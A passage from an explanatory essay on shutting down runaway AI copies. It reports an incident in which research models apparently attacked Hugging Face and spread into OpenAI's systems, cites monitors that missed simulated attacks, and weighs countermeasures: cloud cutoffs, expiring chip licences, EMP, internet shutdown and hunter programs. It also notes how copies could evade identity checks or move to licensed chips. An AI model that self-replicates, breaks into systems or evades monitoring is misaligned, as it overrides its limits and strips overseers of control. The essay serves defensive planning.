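Hugging Face did better without knowing whose models were attacking it. According to OpenAI (2026), it had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' security teams made contact. If that is what ended the attack on 13 July, containment took about four days by Hugging Face's dates. But it protected only Hugging Face. The models were still running, and on 19 July OpenAI's agents were getting into more of OpenAI's own systems, Sabin reports. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack, which it could do because it controlled the weights.

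OpenAI now requires staff to pause an agent's activity if its monitoring system flags the agent as dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. A day would be ample time to respond, but OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and in June its staff received an alert and let the test continue. Anthropic's monitoring also missed attacks when the company tested it on 40 simulated ones, ten times each. It never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time.

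Other companies also tend to take days to notice a break-in, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10. If every copy made another at the pace of Palisade's chain, one copy would become 1,024 in about nine hours. In reality, most attempts might fail, and vulnerable servers with the right processors would soon run short. But if detection takes days, that shortage will limit the spread long before any defender does.

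### Cutting off rented computers

Someone who has a large model but no data centre will probably rent processors from a cloud provider. The provider can stop the copy by closing the account or switching off the server, and nothing the model does inside the server can prevent this. Amazon had similar control when it cut its customers off from Fable 5, except that Amazon knew what it was hosting. A provider often doesn't know what a customer's server is running and may have promised not to look.

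Providers could require customers to prove their identity before renting many processors. This would turn away some thieves, and investigators who found one copy could look for other accounts under the same name. The checks would also burden honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to keep their work private.

Identity checks may not be much of an obstacle to a capable model. In AISI's tests, models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stage at which they would meet such checks. A human thief could rent through a front company. The checks also wouldn't stop a copy that had broken into a legitimate customer's server, as the copies in Palisade's trials were meant to do, because the provider would see an approved customer doing something that many of its customers do.

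Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose giving AI agents identifiers that others can verify cryptographically, starting with agents that deal with power grids and other critical infrastructure. A runaway copy would be unlikely to have one, so operators could look more closely at agents without them. Today's products have a narrower purpose. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single agent or a company's whole account and block the passwords and keys the agent relies on. That should work well on an agent inside the company, but it wouldn't stop a stolen copy that runs elsewhere and doesn't need those keys.

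### Chips that need a renewable licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. In principle this could stop a copy on a machine that nobody had found. Each chip would hold a licence with an expiry date, and the licensing body would send a new signed licence before that date. If none arrived, the chip would stop. Like Adobe Flash's expiry date, this fail-closed design doesn't depend on a shutdown message getting through on the day. It might work against a hostile government, if that government's chips had the mechanism and its engineers couldn't defeat it.

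The length of the licence would determine how fast a shutdown worked. If licences lasted 30 days and expired at evenly spread times, and the licensing body refused all renewals, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. Daily licences would stop all the chips within a day, but a day-long fault at the licensing body could then stop chips that hospitals and banks were using. Microsoft has delayed its compulsory Secure Boot revocation for more than three years to avoid a smaller risk of the same kind.

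The licensing body would also have to decide which chips to cut off. A chip's licence would not show which model it was running, so the body would have to stop either suspected owners' chips or everyone's. If it stopped only some, a copy could move to a chip that still had a valid licence. For the 753-billion-parameter model, that would take less than an hour on a fast connection.

The scheme was still a proposal when Axios described it after the July incident. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism. Chips sold without it would keep working until they wore out, and models small enough to run on a laptop don't need such chips.

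There is also a serious political objection. Whoever issued the licences could switch off the AI industry of a rival or an ally. Customers abroad who didn't trust the issuer never to do this would have a strong reason to buy chips from a country outside the scheme, which would weaken it.

### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter programs

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States might do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world.

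The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding also cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses might therefore spare the processors but wreck the power grid, which would hamper both the AI and the people trying to fight it. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer doubted that all the conditions for success could be met.

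The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the copies from spreading and working together. The United States could try to disable the system that translates internet names into numeric addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are American and the other three are in allied countries. But many networks keep their own records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could connect by numeric address instead. Disabling the systems that route traffic would require control of most of the world's largest network operators, many of which are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

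Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already on servers could keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet while banks, emergency services and much else struggled to function.

Vermeer also considered using AI against a rogue AI. One kind of program, which the paper calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for copies and delete them. The FBI has removed malware in a similar way, but it used commands that the malware already accepted or keys obtained from the operators. A hunter program would have to break into machines that a capable opponent was defending. Vermeer was unsure that a program independent enough to win would also stay under human control. The hunter might have one important advantage, because its makers could run it in the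 best data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

Vermeer thought these programs relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but called them highly speculative. The paper concludes that existing tools would probably be unreliable, which makes it more important to prevent a crisis, and that governments should plan together before one happens. It is pessimistic partly because it deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and assumed that the AI was already spread around the world or soon would be. Vermeer says local measures would probably be better where authorities know which buildings to target.

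### Does concentrated hardware make a shutdown feasible?

The hardware figures give some reason for optimism about large models, because authorities would be dealing with perhaps hundreds of companies instead of millions of households. Some owners of Conficker-infected computers ignored repeated warnings, but a data centre's managers have staff on duty, legal obligations and a strong interest in removing an intruder that is using expensive equipment. They can also cut the power, which software cannot prevent. Rogue copies need processors and electricity for as long as they run, so even a search that missed some of them would reduce what they could do.

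The optimistic case assumes early detection. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They found no agreed threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments keep track of computing resources, so investigators would at least know where to look. Meanwhile, according to Air and colleagues, OpenAI no longer bases release decisions on a model's ability to copy itself, and Anthropic has removed that ability from the list of those that trigger one set of stronger safeguards.

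Late detection matters more when copies can multiply in hours. If five copies out of 1,000 survived a clean-up and doubled every hour, they would number 1,000 again in less than eight hours. They could multiply that fast only if they found new hardware, so the authorities would need to secure the machines they had cleaned and immediately warn the owners of similar ones.

National borders would slow efforts to stop the copies. Palisade's chain reached four countries in under three hours. The clean-up of the PlugX worm took ten months to begin, largely because each country had to settle the legal questions for itself. Governments might move faster in an emergency, but they would first have to agree on what they were facing.

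*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND put this problem to groups playing the US president's senior security advisers. The players faced a huge cyberattack and learned only about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Until then, they favoured incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not prepared one. Because the agents had already spread widely in the scenario, the exercises are better evidence of poor preparation than of what a faster response could achieve.

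Each position is right about a different case. For a large model on servers in cooperative countries, a shutdown looks feasible if someone detects the copies within hours and the cloud providers already know whom to contact and what they may switch off. Agreeing on this in advance would be a small burden compared with the options in Vermeer's paper. For a small model, controlling hardware would barely help, because any of millions of ordinary computers could be running it.

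A large model would be hardest to stop if a government had the weights and its own data centres. Early detection would give other countries more time to negotiate, but no control over the machines. Unless those machines had chips that needed a foreign licence, the other countries would have to rely on persuasion, sanctions or an attack.
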